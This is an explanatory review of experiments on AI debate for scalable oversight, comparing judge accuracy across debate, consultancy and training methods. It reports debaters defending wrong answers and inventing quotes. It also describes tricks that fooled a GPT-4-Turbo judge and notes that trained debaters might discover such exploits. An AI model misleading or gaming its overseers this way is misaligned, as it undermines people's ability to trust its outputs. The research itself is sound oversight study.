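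Khan et al. also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates. Both were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, so the trend does not require the selector and the judge to be the same model. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges at every level of debater. Weaker judges were also less able to tell strong debaters from weak ones. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the best-of-32 version of GPT-4-Turbo had an 82% win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with only 70% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Some of the gains from sampling seemed specific to GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, since Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 finished fourth when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge but seventh and eighth with the other two.

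Human judges are a more independent test, since none of the selectors was based on a human's preferences. In a separate batch of 32 questions, they judged two weaker debaters: Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). In debates, they were less accurate with either of these than with GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated 141). But results for the two weaker debaters were very similar even though their ratings differed by 139 points, so the ratings from model judges predict human accuracy only roughly.

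The human data provide less evidence about the effect of optimisation itself. Human accuracy in static debates was between 86% and 92% in every batch with GPT-4 models, including the earliest, which used no best-of-N sampling. Humans clearly did worse with weaker models, but there is no visible sign that optimising a strong model helped them. Because each batch had different questions, a modest gain could have gone undetected.

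Two relatively simple changes made GPT-4-Turbo a more accurate judge of debates. Taking the majority of three verdicts added four percentage points to its accuracy, and showing it a few earlier debates with the correct answers added about six. In consultancy, majority voting slightly lowered accuracy.

### Quotes did more than arguments

To see what the debaters' words contribute, Khan and colleagues let the debaters give only quotes, only arguments, or both as usual. GPT-4-Turbo was both the debater, with best-of-16, and the judge. Accuracy was highest with quotes alone, much lower with both, and lowest with arguments alone, because a debater on the wrong side could then lie more easily.

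In this experiment, the arguments made the judge less accurate. The researchers kept the arguments because a bare list of quotes is unnatural to read and further from how people use language models. The result fits the 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, and it supports the idea that an opponent helps mainly by showing the judge the other side's evidence. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

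This also fits how stronger debaters behaved. They used more and longer verified quotes and invented fewer quotes. On these questions, debaters seem to have become more persuasive at least partly by finding better evidence in the story.

Model judges had to be told to take the quote check into account. With the first version of the judge's prompt, GPT-4-Turbo trusted unverified quotes as much as verified ones. The researchers tested this on 150 questions by relabelling one side's verified quotes as unverified in finished debates, which made no difference to accuracy. After they rewrote the prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were labelled unverified and low when the correct side's were. Following the labels protects the judge against invented quotes but not against genuine ones used misleadingly.

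### More rounds and more samples

Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after only one or two, even though more rounds give each side more chances to refute the other. With further rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly. The researchers suspect that the wrong side becomes more convincing as a debate goes on, partly because the correct side fails to find its best quotes. They still chose three rounds, so that each debater could attack in the second and defend in the third.

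The model judges did well with one-round debates, which contain no direct replies. This suggests that they gained more from seeing evidence for both answers than from the rebuttals. Human judges may differ, since some in Michael and colleagues' study reached the wrong answer after stopping too early.

GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness stopped rising beyond best-of-16, perhaps because the researchers had raised the sampling temperature for best-of-32, which makes the candidates more varied but also more erratic. Judges' accuracy rose with persuasiveness among the debaters tested, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would keep rising with far more persuasive ones. Kenton and colleagues later repeated the comparison with other models and on more tasks. They also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the improvement was smaller, and best-of-N sampling made little difference.

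## The same debates on tasks with and without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues reported gains only with stories that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran similar debates on nine tasks. Six had no hidden text, so the debaters could offer the judge only better reasoning or more knowledge. The researchers drew 128 questions from each task and made about five million calls to language models. Debate again helped most judges on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks it gave little or no benefit, and a judge that was itself a copy of the debaters often did worse with a debate than without one.

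### Nine tasks and four judges

One of the three hidden-text tasks uses the same QuALITY questions as Khan and colleagues. Another uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. A model could probably answer some of these questions from memory. The third uses GPQA, a set of very hard biology, physics and chemistry questions whose answers are difficult to find online. Its hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so the copy arguing for a wrong answer has to find support in a text that explains why that answer is wrong.

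Five tasks are closed, meaning the debaters and the judge see the same material. They are GPQA without the explanations, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods), GSM8K (school mathematics) and PrOntoQA (logic puzzles in everyday words). The ninth task, MMMU, has university-level questions with images that the debaters and the judge can all see.

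A PrOntoQA puzzle lists premises such as "Fae is a cat" and asks whether a conclusion about Fae is true. Each of the two answers is a complete chain of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues made the wrong answer by swapping "is" and "is not" in the right one. In the mathematics task, each answer is a short program, and the wrong one computes the wrong number. The judge has to follow the steps in both tasks because a verified quote can't settle the dispute.

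In every debate, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued assigned sides for three rounds, writing at the same time. They used best-of-4 sampling, with Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing among the four candidates by comparing them directly with each other, whereas Khan and colleagues' study compared them with a dummy reply. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. None of them had been trained to judge debates.

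### Debate compared with the judge alone

Kenton and colleagues show the accuracies in charts without exact figures, so the table gives the direction of each comparison between debate and the no-help baseline, with the p-values they report.

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Closed tasks | Image task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Debate worse | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | not tested |
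| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

GPT-3.5's result is the only positive result on tasks without a hidden text, and it is weak evidence. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, and the four tests were independent, at least one test would still produce a p-value this low about 14% of the time.

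Debate beat consultancy on both the hidden-text and the closed tasks. Until then, researchers had shown this only on QuALITY. (On the image task, the main text of the study calls consultancy significantly worse than the other formats, but an appendix makes an exception of this task when it reports low p-values for debate against consultancy.)

On hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the text. Even Gemma 7B did better with the whole article than with a stronger model's debate about it. Debate is therefore a partial substitute for the text, at least for judges that can read it.

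Most changes to the format had little effect. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and replacing best-of-4 sampling with a single sample barely lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call these two results mildly negative for debate as a training method, since later rounds are supposed to let debaters expose each other's errors and best-of-N sampling stands in for training. Showing the judge up to six example debates did not help significantly, and it did not matter whether the debaters wrote at the same time or in turn. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning in the debate.

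They also rated five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4, in one-round debates against each other. All five were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. On hidden-text tasks, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings, and the correct side's advantage seemed to grow slightly. On closed tasks, the debaters had similar ratings and judge accuracies, and the correct side's advantage showed no clear trend. The strong relationship that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend on a judge who can learn the facts only from the debaters.

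### When the judge is another copy

When Gemini Pro 1.5 judges its own debates, the judge and both debaters are copies of one model, so on closed tasks the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the strongest of the four judges, yet on these tasks it was less accurate after reading a debate than when it answered alone. Kenton and colleagues think this condition reveals little about scalable oversight, where the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters. It does show that debate can lower accuracy when the debaters have no new knowledge to give the judge.

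The researchers read 24 of the debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 gave the wrong verdict, half from the logic dataset PrOntoQA and half from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, so the debaters had not both missed it in those cases, but the judge, another copy of the same model, did not make use of this.

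The mistakes on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the debater on the wrong side chose an interpretation that suited its answer. In two others, that debater drew an inattentive judge's attention to only part of the question.

Khan and colleagues had similar difficulties before they settled on QuALITY. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, they tried ten benchmarks on which GPT-4 alone scored above 70%. Debate did worse than a single GPT-4 on all of them except TruthfulQA. They compared debate with the best of several ways of prompting the single model, including step-by-step reasoning, which made the comparison a demanding one for debate.

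Khan and colleagues then tried GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored below 40% even with examples and step-by-step reasoning. The debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to build a persuasive case, but Khan and colleagues observed this informally and published no accuracy figures for these debates. Using a weaker judge did not help either. Claude 2 was no more accurate on tasks such as MMLU when it read debates between copies of GPT-4 than when it answered alone, which they blamed on its limited ability to weigh arguments.

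Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, later wrote on the Alignment Forum that debate mostly made things worse when the model's accuracy was already very high, and that the debaters could not produce valid arguments when its accuracy was poor. He did not consider the negative results strong evidence, because the team had spent only a few weeks on these tests and had done no training.

On datasets like MMLU, debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded, and Khan and colleagues could not prevent this by changing the prompts. Concessions make judging easier, so they cannot be the reason debate scored so badly.

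### Open debate and the model's own mistakes

A developer who doesn't know the right answer would more naturally ask the model for its answer, and then decide whether to reward it, than assign sides. Kenton and colleagues compared two ways to help a judge make that decision. In open consultancy, a consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right. In open debate, a protagonist defends the answer it thinks is right and an antagonist has to defend the alternative.

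Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 88% of questions in the hidden-text tasks, 84% in the closed tasks and 71% in the image task. A judge can therefore reach high accuracy just by agreeing with it. Let q be the share of questions on which the model chooses correctly, and let a_C and a_W be the judge's accuracy when the model's choice is correct and when it is wrong. Then

judge accuracy = q × a_C + (1 − q) × a_W.

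On the hidden-text tasks, a judge that always agrees has a_C = 1 and a_W = 0, so its accuracy is 88%. But this judge is useless as a source of rewards, because it rewards mistakes and correct answers alike. Suppose a more critical judge has a_C = 0.9 and a_W = 0.5. Its accuracy is slightly lower, about 85%, but it withholds the reward from half of the model's mistakes. Of the answers it rewards, 93% are correct, compared with 88% for the judge that always agrees.

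These invented figures resemble the pattern Kenton and colleagues found. In open consultancy, judges mostly sided with the consultant whether its choice was right or wrong. In open debate, they were a little less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. General scepticism alone would not explain this, because a judge that simply disagreed more often at random would lose as much accuracy in the first case as it gained in the second. Open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy on the hidden-text tasks and, for the weaker judges, on the other tasks too. For training, though, open debate is less likely to reinforce the model's existing errors.

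For this comparison, the researchers reused the debates in which each copy was assigned a side. They labelled as protagonist whichever copy had the side that Gemini Pro 1.5 picks when asked the question directly. Nothing in the copies' prompts distinguished protagonist from antagonist. The results show how judges respond to such debates, but not whether a model would argue differently for an answer it had chosen itself.

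The relabelling provides some evidence about copies. Whenever the protagonist was wrong, the antagonist was defending a correct answer that the same model would have rejected. Judges were still much more likely to find the correct answer than in open consultancy. So one copy can make a useful case against a mistaken belief that both share, provided someone assigns it that side. If both copies could choose freely, they would often choose the same wrong answer, and the judge might never hear the case against it. Kenton and colleagues also propose testing this version, where both copies choose, and think it might improve judge accuracy.

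### Training the judge on debates

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the trouble on closed tasks came partly from training, because developers train language models a great deal on answering questions directly and probably very little on judging debates. The researchers suggested fine-tuning models to judge debates.

In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, George and colleagues (2024) tried this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. For each question, they kept only the correct answer and the wrong answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated most plausible. They fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates labelled with the correct answer, and fine-tuned a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates, as Radhakrishnan had done at Anthropic. They then tested both on 1,000 other questions.

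| Base model of the judge | Blind judge | Judge of debates between copies of GPT-4o | Same, with best-of-4 | Judge of debates between copies of its own base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 73.15% | 75.20% | 69.75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.00% | 79.25% | 79.75% | 77.65% |
| GPT-4o | 79.80% | – | – | 82.85% (not significant) |

Both weaker judges were about six points more accurate with debates between copies of GPT-4o using best-of-4. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between its own copies, as expected if debaters can help only by supplying knowledge the judge lacks. But GPT-4o mini gained nearly five points from debates between its own copies. This may be because the debaters reasoned step by step in private notes, while the blind judge learned only to give the answer. So some of the gain may come from extra reasoning that the judge could have done by itself.

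With GPT-4o's help, GPT-4o mini was almost as accurate as the blind GPT-4o judge. That is a good result for a weak supervisor, but the developer could have got the same accuracy by fine-tuning GPT-4o and asking it directly. George and colleagues report no consultancy condition, so a single explanation from GPT-4o might have helped the judge as much as a debate did.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than the blind judge with every debater. This comparison favours the blind judge, which had been trained on 500 similar questions. The headline benefit of fine-tuning on debates also disappeared when George and colleagues trained judges on debates from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They presume that the judge eventually learned to ignore the debates.

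Judge accuracy again rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. A reader commented on the post that the judge had been trained on GPT-4o's debates, so it might do worse with weaker debaters only because it was less familiar with their debates. The reply was that an untrained judge ranked the debaters in much the same order. This supports the ratings, but it doesn't show that the trained judge's accuracy would still rise with them if the judge were equally familiar with every debater. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the New York University study, called George's results "very preliminary" and DeepMind's results on closed tasks a little disappointing.

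Khan and colleagues had also fine-tuned a judge, though for hidden-text debates. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from the human debates at New York University. It became more accurate when trained to output only the correct letter, but less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. Along with the DeepMind result on step-by-step reasoning, this suggests that getting a weak judge to deliberate more cannot replace training it on labelled examples.

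### Judges whose beliefs are known in advance

A judge's accuracy after a debate reflects both what the judge already knew and what the judge learned from the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by recording each judge's answer before and after the debate. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Neither had a source text, and no program checked their evidence.

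The questions cover ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of specific statements for each topic. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. Someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably prefer the false statement. Each copy had to argue from the general view behind its statement, in three turns of at most 100 words.

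The human judges came from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Among those who judged a single debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92), with p = 0.028. In a separate group, consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The 16-point increase is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. The debate group happened to start below chance, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups also ended only nine points apart, a gap that chance could produce in samples this small. In another group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read a debate but before they discussed it with others. That rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it was in the same direction and from a more typical starting point.

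Human judges who were confident after the debate were right more often. People who had read debates, alone or before a discussion, were right 61% of the time overall, and those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

Model judges already knew most of the answers. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers did nothing to influence their beliefs.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
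|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's fall in accuracy was not quite significant, but its similar fall after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, was significant (p = 0.041). Gemma-3-4B, the small open model in the table, dropped to roughly chance. Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly. For these judges, reading a capable model's case for a false statement reduced accuracy more than reading the opposing case restored it.

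To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general view of each topic. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned view. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true view and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false view. These results are hard to interpret, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, because the judge was told both to stay faithful to the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that doesn't change its answer may be following the first instruction rather than finding the debate unconvincing.

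The gap between debaters and judges was narrow for the commercial models, although the study's title calls the model judges weaker. Carro and colleagues chose the judges by their scores on general benchmarks and did not measure how often Claude Opus 4.5 itself could give the right answer. The debaters may have had almost nothing to add for a judge that already scores above 90%. No experts checked the statements, so a few of the apparent mistakes could be errors in the answer key.

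### Why the hidden text makes such a difference

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge must revise an existing belief. This would explain why their human judges gained from debate and most of their model judges did not. It also fits the hidden-text tasks, where the judge starts close to chance and any genuine quote is informative. Carro and colleagues note that Elasky and colleagues found similar null effects on code and logic tasks when the critic had no advantage over the judge.

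If this is right, hidden-text tasks make debate look more effective than it is, because almost any procedure that brings relevant passages to the judge will beat guessing, even one without rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues raise this concern about QuALITY themselves. Extra rounds did not help there, so they suspect that the questions give debaters no advantage for exposing flaws in an opponent's answer. The 2018 proposal depends on that advantage. They also doubt that human supervisors of far more capable systems could count on having a reliable quote checker.

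But a lack of information doesn't explain why debate beats consultancy, since a consultant can quote the hidden text too. Debate does better partly because consultancy is a weak baseline. According to Michael, the model judge in Khan's study sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, which would cap its accuracy at 60% by the limit derived earlier. On closed tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 was most accurate with no help, less accurate with debate and least accurate with consultancy. The consultant made the judge less accurate, and adding a second copy to argue the other side recovered only part of the lost accuracy. An opponent that counters a misleading argument is useful, but a developer could avoid the same loss by not showing the judge any arguments.

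Lack of practice at judging is the most hopeful explanation for the poor results on closed tasks, because developers could fix it. The logic debates at DeepMind support this explanation, since the judge often chose wrongly even though the debate included the correct objection. The results from George and colleagues partly support it. Their trained GPT-3.5 judge gained from debates between copies of GPT-4o but not from debates between copies of GPT-3.5, so even a trained judge may need debaters that know more than it does.

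Shared weights cannot explain the difference between tasks, because the debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 in all nine tasks. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would need to train a weak judge on debates about a closed task. They would then need to compare it, on the same questions, with a judge trained to answer alone and a judge trained on single arguments from the stronger model. George and colleagues ran the first comparison, but Kenton's and Carro's teams did not train their judges.

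## Training an 8-billion-parameter model to debate itself

Irving and colleagues proposed training a model by having it debate itself, but most later researchers did not train their debaters. Radhakrishnan trained debaters at Anthropic and saw no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues, at New York University, tried again in 2024 with a small open model. Their judge became slightly but significantly more accurate as the debaters learned to win. The baselines they added suggest that rebuttals contributed little to this improvement.

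The debates again used hidden-text questions from the hard part of QuALITY and set the correct answer against the most tempting wrong one. Each debate had two turns, and the copies wrote simultaneously in both. The judge then read all four speeches, with quotes marked as genuine or invented, named a winner, and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%.

The debater was Meta's Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model. Debate is meant for judges that are less capable than the debaters, but here the debaters' only advantage was access to the story. Arnesen, writing as samarnesen (2024) in *NYU Debate Training Update*, had explained that open models made too many errors as judges.

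### A judge trained on human verdicts

Without further training, GPT-4-Turbo had two faults as a source of rewards. It agreed with consultants 72% of the time, and it was overconfident, giving probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that a good speech and a mediocre one could earn almost the same reward.

The judge was also easy to trick. According to samarnesen, its error rate rose by ten percentage points when the researchers began and ended the wrong side's speech with a sentence restating the question and that side's answer. Ending the speech with a line that imitated the format of the judge's verdict worked equally well. A debater trained against such a judge might well find such tricks by itself.

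The researchers therefore trained a judge by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo to predict the human judges' verdicts and stated confidence in 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the studies by Michael's and Khan's teams. Roughly 10% of the human verdicts were wrong. Radhakrishnan had trained his judge on the correct answers instead, which a developer would not have for the questions that debate is supposed to help with. The researchers also tried training on correct answers, but human verdicts produced a better-calibrated judge, probably because correct answers don't show how doubtful a case is.

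A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The researchers used the probability that the fine-tuned judge assigned to each debater's name just before writing the verdict, which was better calibrated than the percentage the judge wrote down.

Fine-tuning also removed the judge's tendency to side with consultants. In the version Arnesen described in his progress report, the two tricks stopped working. In consultancies, the judge's prompt warned that the consultant would defend the wrong answer half the time. It also told the judge to "reason from absence", meaning a weak case should count against an answer because a consultant with better evidence would have used it.

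### Supervised training for the debater

Llama 3 could originally process about 8,000 tokens at a time, and some of the stories are longer than 10,000, so the team started from a version whose limit the company GradientAI had extended to 262,000.

This model was a poor debater. In one published debate, two copies argue over whether a man in a story, on his way to propose to his girlfriend Linda, wants to marry her forever or live with her for a while. Both copies open with "Ladies and gentlemen", and neither quotes the story.

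The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,574 debate speeches to teach it the format. Of these, 564 came from human debaters in Michael's study, and 2,010 came from the strongest debater in Khan's study, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 sampling. They mixed in 1,716 general instructions with answers so that the model would not forget how to follow instructions. They trained a second copy of Llama 3 in a similar way on consultancy speeches to serve as the consultant.

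After this stage, the debaters quoted the story and skipped the greetings. In the debate about Linda, they also repeated the same few sentences until they ran out of space.

### Branching self-play rollouts

In the next stage, the researchers trained the debater by having it debate itself. A single verdict at the end of a debate gives little information about which speeches helped, so they had the debater write alternative speeches at each turn and compared how the debate turned out after each one.

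1. Two copies of the model receive a question and opposing answers. One of them is the target, whose speeches will become training data.
2. The target writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one. This gives two versions of the first turn.
3. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent writes one. There are now four complete debates.
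4. The judge reads each debate separately and gives a probability that the target's answer is correct.
5. The reward for a second speech is the probability from the one debate that contains it. The reward for an opening speech is the average over the two debates that contain it.

As an example with invented judge confidences, suppose the target writes two openings, each with two possible second speeches. After opening 1, the judge's confidence in the target's answer is 0.80 with one second speech and 0.60 with the other, so opening 1 gets the average, 0.70, as its reward. After opening 2, the confidences are 0.50 and 0.40, so its reward is 0.45.

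The tree yields three pairs of speeches: the two openings, the two second speeches after opening 1, and the two after opening 2. Both speeches in a pair are written for the same side in the same situation. Because the opponent replies to each opening separately, an opening that is easy to refute should tend to earn a lower reward. An opening's reward is a noisy estimate, though, because it is based on two debates.

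Each side of a question served as the target once, which gave six pairs per question. With 1,252 questions, the researchers collected 7,512 pairs in each of two iterations. None of the rewards depended on which answer was correct.

### The modified preference loss

Arnesen and colleagues trained the model on these pairs with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Standard DPO takes two texts written for the same prompt, one marked as better. It changes the model's weights so that the better text becomes more probable relative to the worse one, while keeping the model close to its starting point. Standard DPO uses only which text won, but the judge had also supplied a measure of how much better one speech was, and the team changed the loss to use it.

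Let x be the prompt and y₀ and y₁ the two speeches. The probability that the model being trained gives to a speech is π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for its weights, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model from before DPO training. The model's implied preference for y₀ over y₁ is

P_θ(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ( β [ log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) ] ).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. P_θ is above one half if training has raised the probability of y₀ by a larger factor than the probability of y₁.

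The preference that the model should learn comes from the judge:

P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ( γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁) ).

Here r is the reward from the game tree, and γ sets how much a difference in reward should matter. It was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy. The loss to be minimised is

L = H(P, P_θ) + α L_SFT(y_w),

where H(P, P_θ) = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when P_θ equals P. The second term is a small supervised loss, with α = 0.005, that encourages the model to write the speech with the higher reward, y_w. (Arnesen and colleagues print this term as +απ_θ(y_w). Minimising that would make the better speech less likely, so the sign must be a slip.)

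Without the small second term, the loss for a pair is lowest when β times the bracket in P_θ equals γ times the difference in reward. Since γ/β = 14, the ratio between the two speeches' probabilities should grow by a factor of e^(14 × difference in reward). The invented tree then has the following targets.

| Pair | Rewards | Target preference P | Factor by which the probability ratio should grow |
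|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 and opening 2 | 0.70 and 0.45 | 0.85 | 33 |
| Second speeches after opening 1 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Second speeches after opening 2 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.67 | 4 |

Standard DPO would set P to 1 for all three pairs and keep pushing them apart, however small the difference in reward.

The researchers also tried the logarithm and the logit of the judge's confidence as the reward. With logits, which Radhakrishnan had used, a rise in confidence from 50% to 90% counts as much as one from 90% to almost 99%, whereas with plain confidence the first rise counts more than four times as much as the second. All three versions beat standard DPO, and the plain version narrowly beat the other two, winning 58% and 59% of its debates against them.

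After the first iteration, the partly trained model generated a second set of debates. The researchers combined the pairs from both iterations and trained the supervised model again on the whole set. The final model therefore learned from debates generated by two earlier versions of itself, and never practised against its latest version. This is far less self-play than the 2018 proposal described, and it gave the model less opportunity to find weaknesses in the judge.

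### Win rate and judge accuracy

The researchers used 433 questions, none about stories in the training transcripts, to test checkpoints from the last round of training. As in Khan's study, they measured persuasiveness in cross-play debates, which here were between different checkpoints, and they measured judge accuracy in debates between copies of one checkpoint.

According to the Elo ratings, the supervised model won 31% of its debates against the other checkpoints, and the fully trained model won 67%. In direct matches, the fully trained model beat the supervised one 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶).

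The p-value is so small presumably because the test draws on many debates about the same questions. Four points on 433 questions is about 17 questions. If the judge had decided one debate per question before training and one after, the p-value would be about 10⁻⁵ even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. The test is strong evidence that the trained debaters helped this judge on these questions, but weaker evidence that another training run would have the same effect. A debater that the team trained separately for one-turn debates did show a similar trend.

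The win rates imply a difference of about 260 Elo points between the supervised and the trained model. Radhakrishnan's debaters had gained about 100. If accuracy had risen at the same rate per Elo point in his experiment, it would have increased by about 1.5 percentage points, which would have been very hard to detect with 500 questions. The two results may therefore not conflict, although the models, judges and formats also differed.

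Most of the gain in persuasiveness applied whether the model defended a correct answer or a wrong one. As a rough illustration, if accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, the advantage of defending the correct answer grew from about 190 points to about 230 under the Elo formula. The model would have gained roughly 280 points when defending correct answers and 240 when defending wrong ones.

Training made the consultant more persuasive too. The judge sided with the supervised consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one 50% (52% elsewhere in the same study). Judge accuracy showed no clear trend. If accuracy stayed exactly level, the judge became 14 points more likely to believe the consultant both when it was right and when it was wrong. The limit on accuracy that applied to Khan's consultancies cannot explain this, because at a win rate of 50% it would allow the judge to be right every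 time.

### Two stronger versions of consultancy

In debate, unlike ordinary consultancy, the judge sees arguments for both answers, sees them side by side, and sees the debaters respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines to separate the effects of these differences.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads two separate consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, and the researchers average the results. If the judge gives confidence c_A to the consultant for answer A and c_B to the consultant for B, the combined probability for A is (c_A + 1 − c_B)/2, which is above one half whenever c_A is greater than c_B. Suppose the judge gives 70% confidence to the correct consultant and 55% to the wrong one. In single consultancy, the judge would choose the wrong answer after reading the wrong consultant. Ensembling gives the correct answer because 70% is higher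 than 55%. A general tendency to believe or disbelieve consultants largely cancels out.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript and gives one verdict. The transcript looks like a debate, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches. Both baselines use the same consultant model, which was trained to win single consultancies.

The table gives judge accuracy averaged over all checkpoints. To measure difficulty, the researchers also asked the supervised debater which answer it would rather defend. It picked the correct answer on 66% of the questions.

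| Format | All questions | Debater picks the correct answer | Debater picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Of the nine points between single consultancy and debate, four come from hearing a case for each answer and another three from reading the two cases together. Neither requires the two copies to interact. At most two points come from what distinguishes a debate from two independent speeches.

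Debate's two-point advantage over double consultancy shrank to 0.3 points on questions where the debater picked the correct answer and grew to 3.7 points on the others. The second group is small, about 150 questions, but it matters more for oversight. Both copies there start from a model that prefers the wrong answer, and the judge still chose correctly about two-thirds of the time, which fits the results of Kenton and colleagues' open debates. Accuracy also rose with the debaters' skill in both groups (p < 10⁻⁴ in each).

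Overall, the judge did better after a debate (77%) than it would have by accepting the supervised debater's own choice (66%). This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the model was trained to defend the answers it was given, not to choose between them.

### Rebuttals made little difference

The team trained a separate model for one-turn debates, in which neither copy has seen anything from the other, and found that the judge was just as accurate as with two-turn debates. This suggests that rebuttals were not important. Khan's and Kenton's studies had similar results for model judges, but their debaters had not been trained to win.

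The explanation could be that the debaters did not produce worthwhile rebuttals or that the judge did not use them. The published transcripts suggest that the debaters were at least part of the problem, since some of their speeches are rebuttals only in form. In the fully trained model's version of the debate about Linda, the copy arguing for a temporary arrangement claims in its opening speech that its opponent's quotes are not in the text, before it could have seen any. In its second speech, it again accuses the opponent of inventing a quote, then gives the same quote itself, which the quote check confirms as genuine.

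Removing the rebuttals also made no measurable difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used much stronger debaters, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. An eight-billion-parameter model may be too weak to find real flaws, but this result suggests that weakness isn't the only reason rebuttals don't help.

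That result is weaker evidence against refutation than it seems, because Elasky and colleagues ran proposer-critic debates, in which the critic reads the proposer's answer before writing. The critic's first statement can already point out an error, so removing the later speeches still leaves one round of criticism. In Arnesen's one-turn debates, the copies can only guess what they are arguing against. Further rounds may also matter more during training than in a test with fixed weights. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and found that an extra round compensated for a weaker judge.

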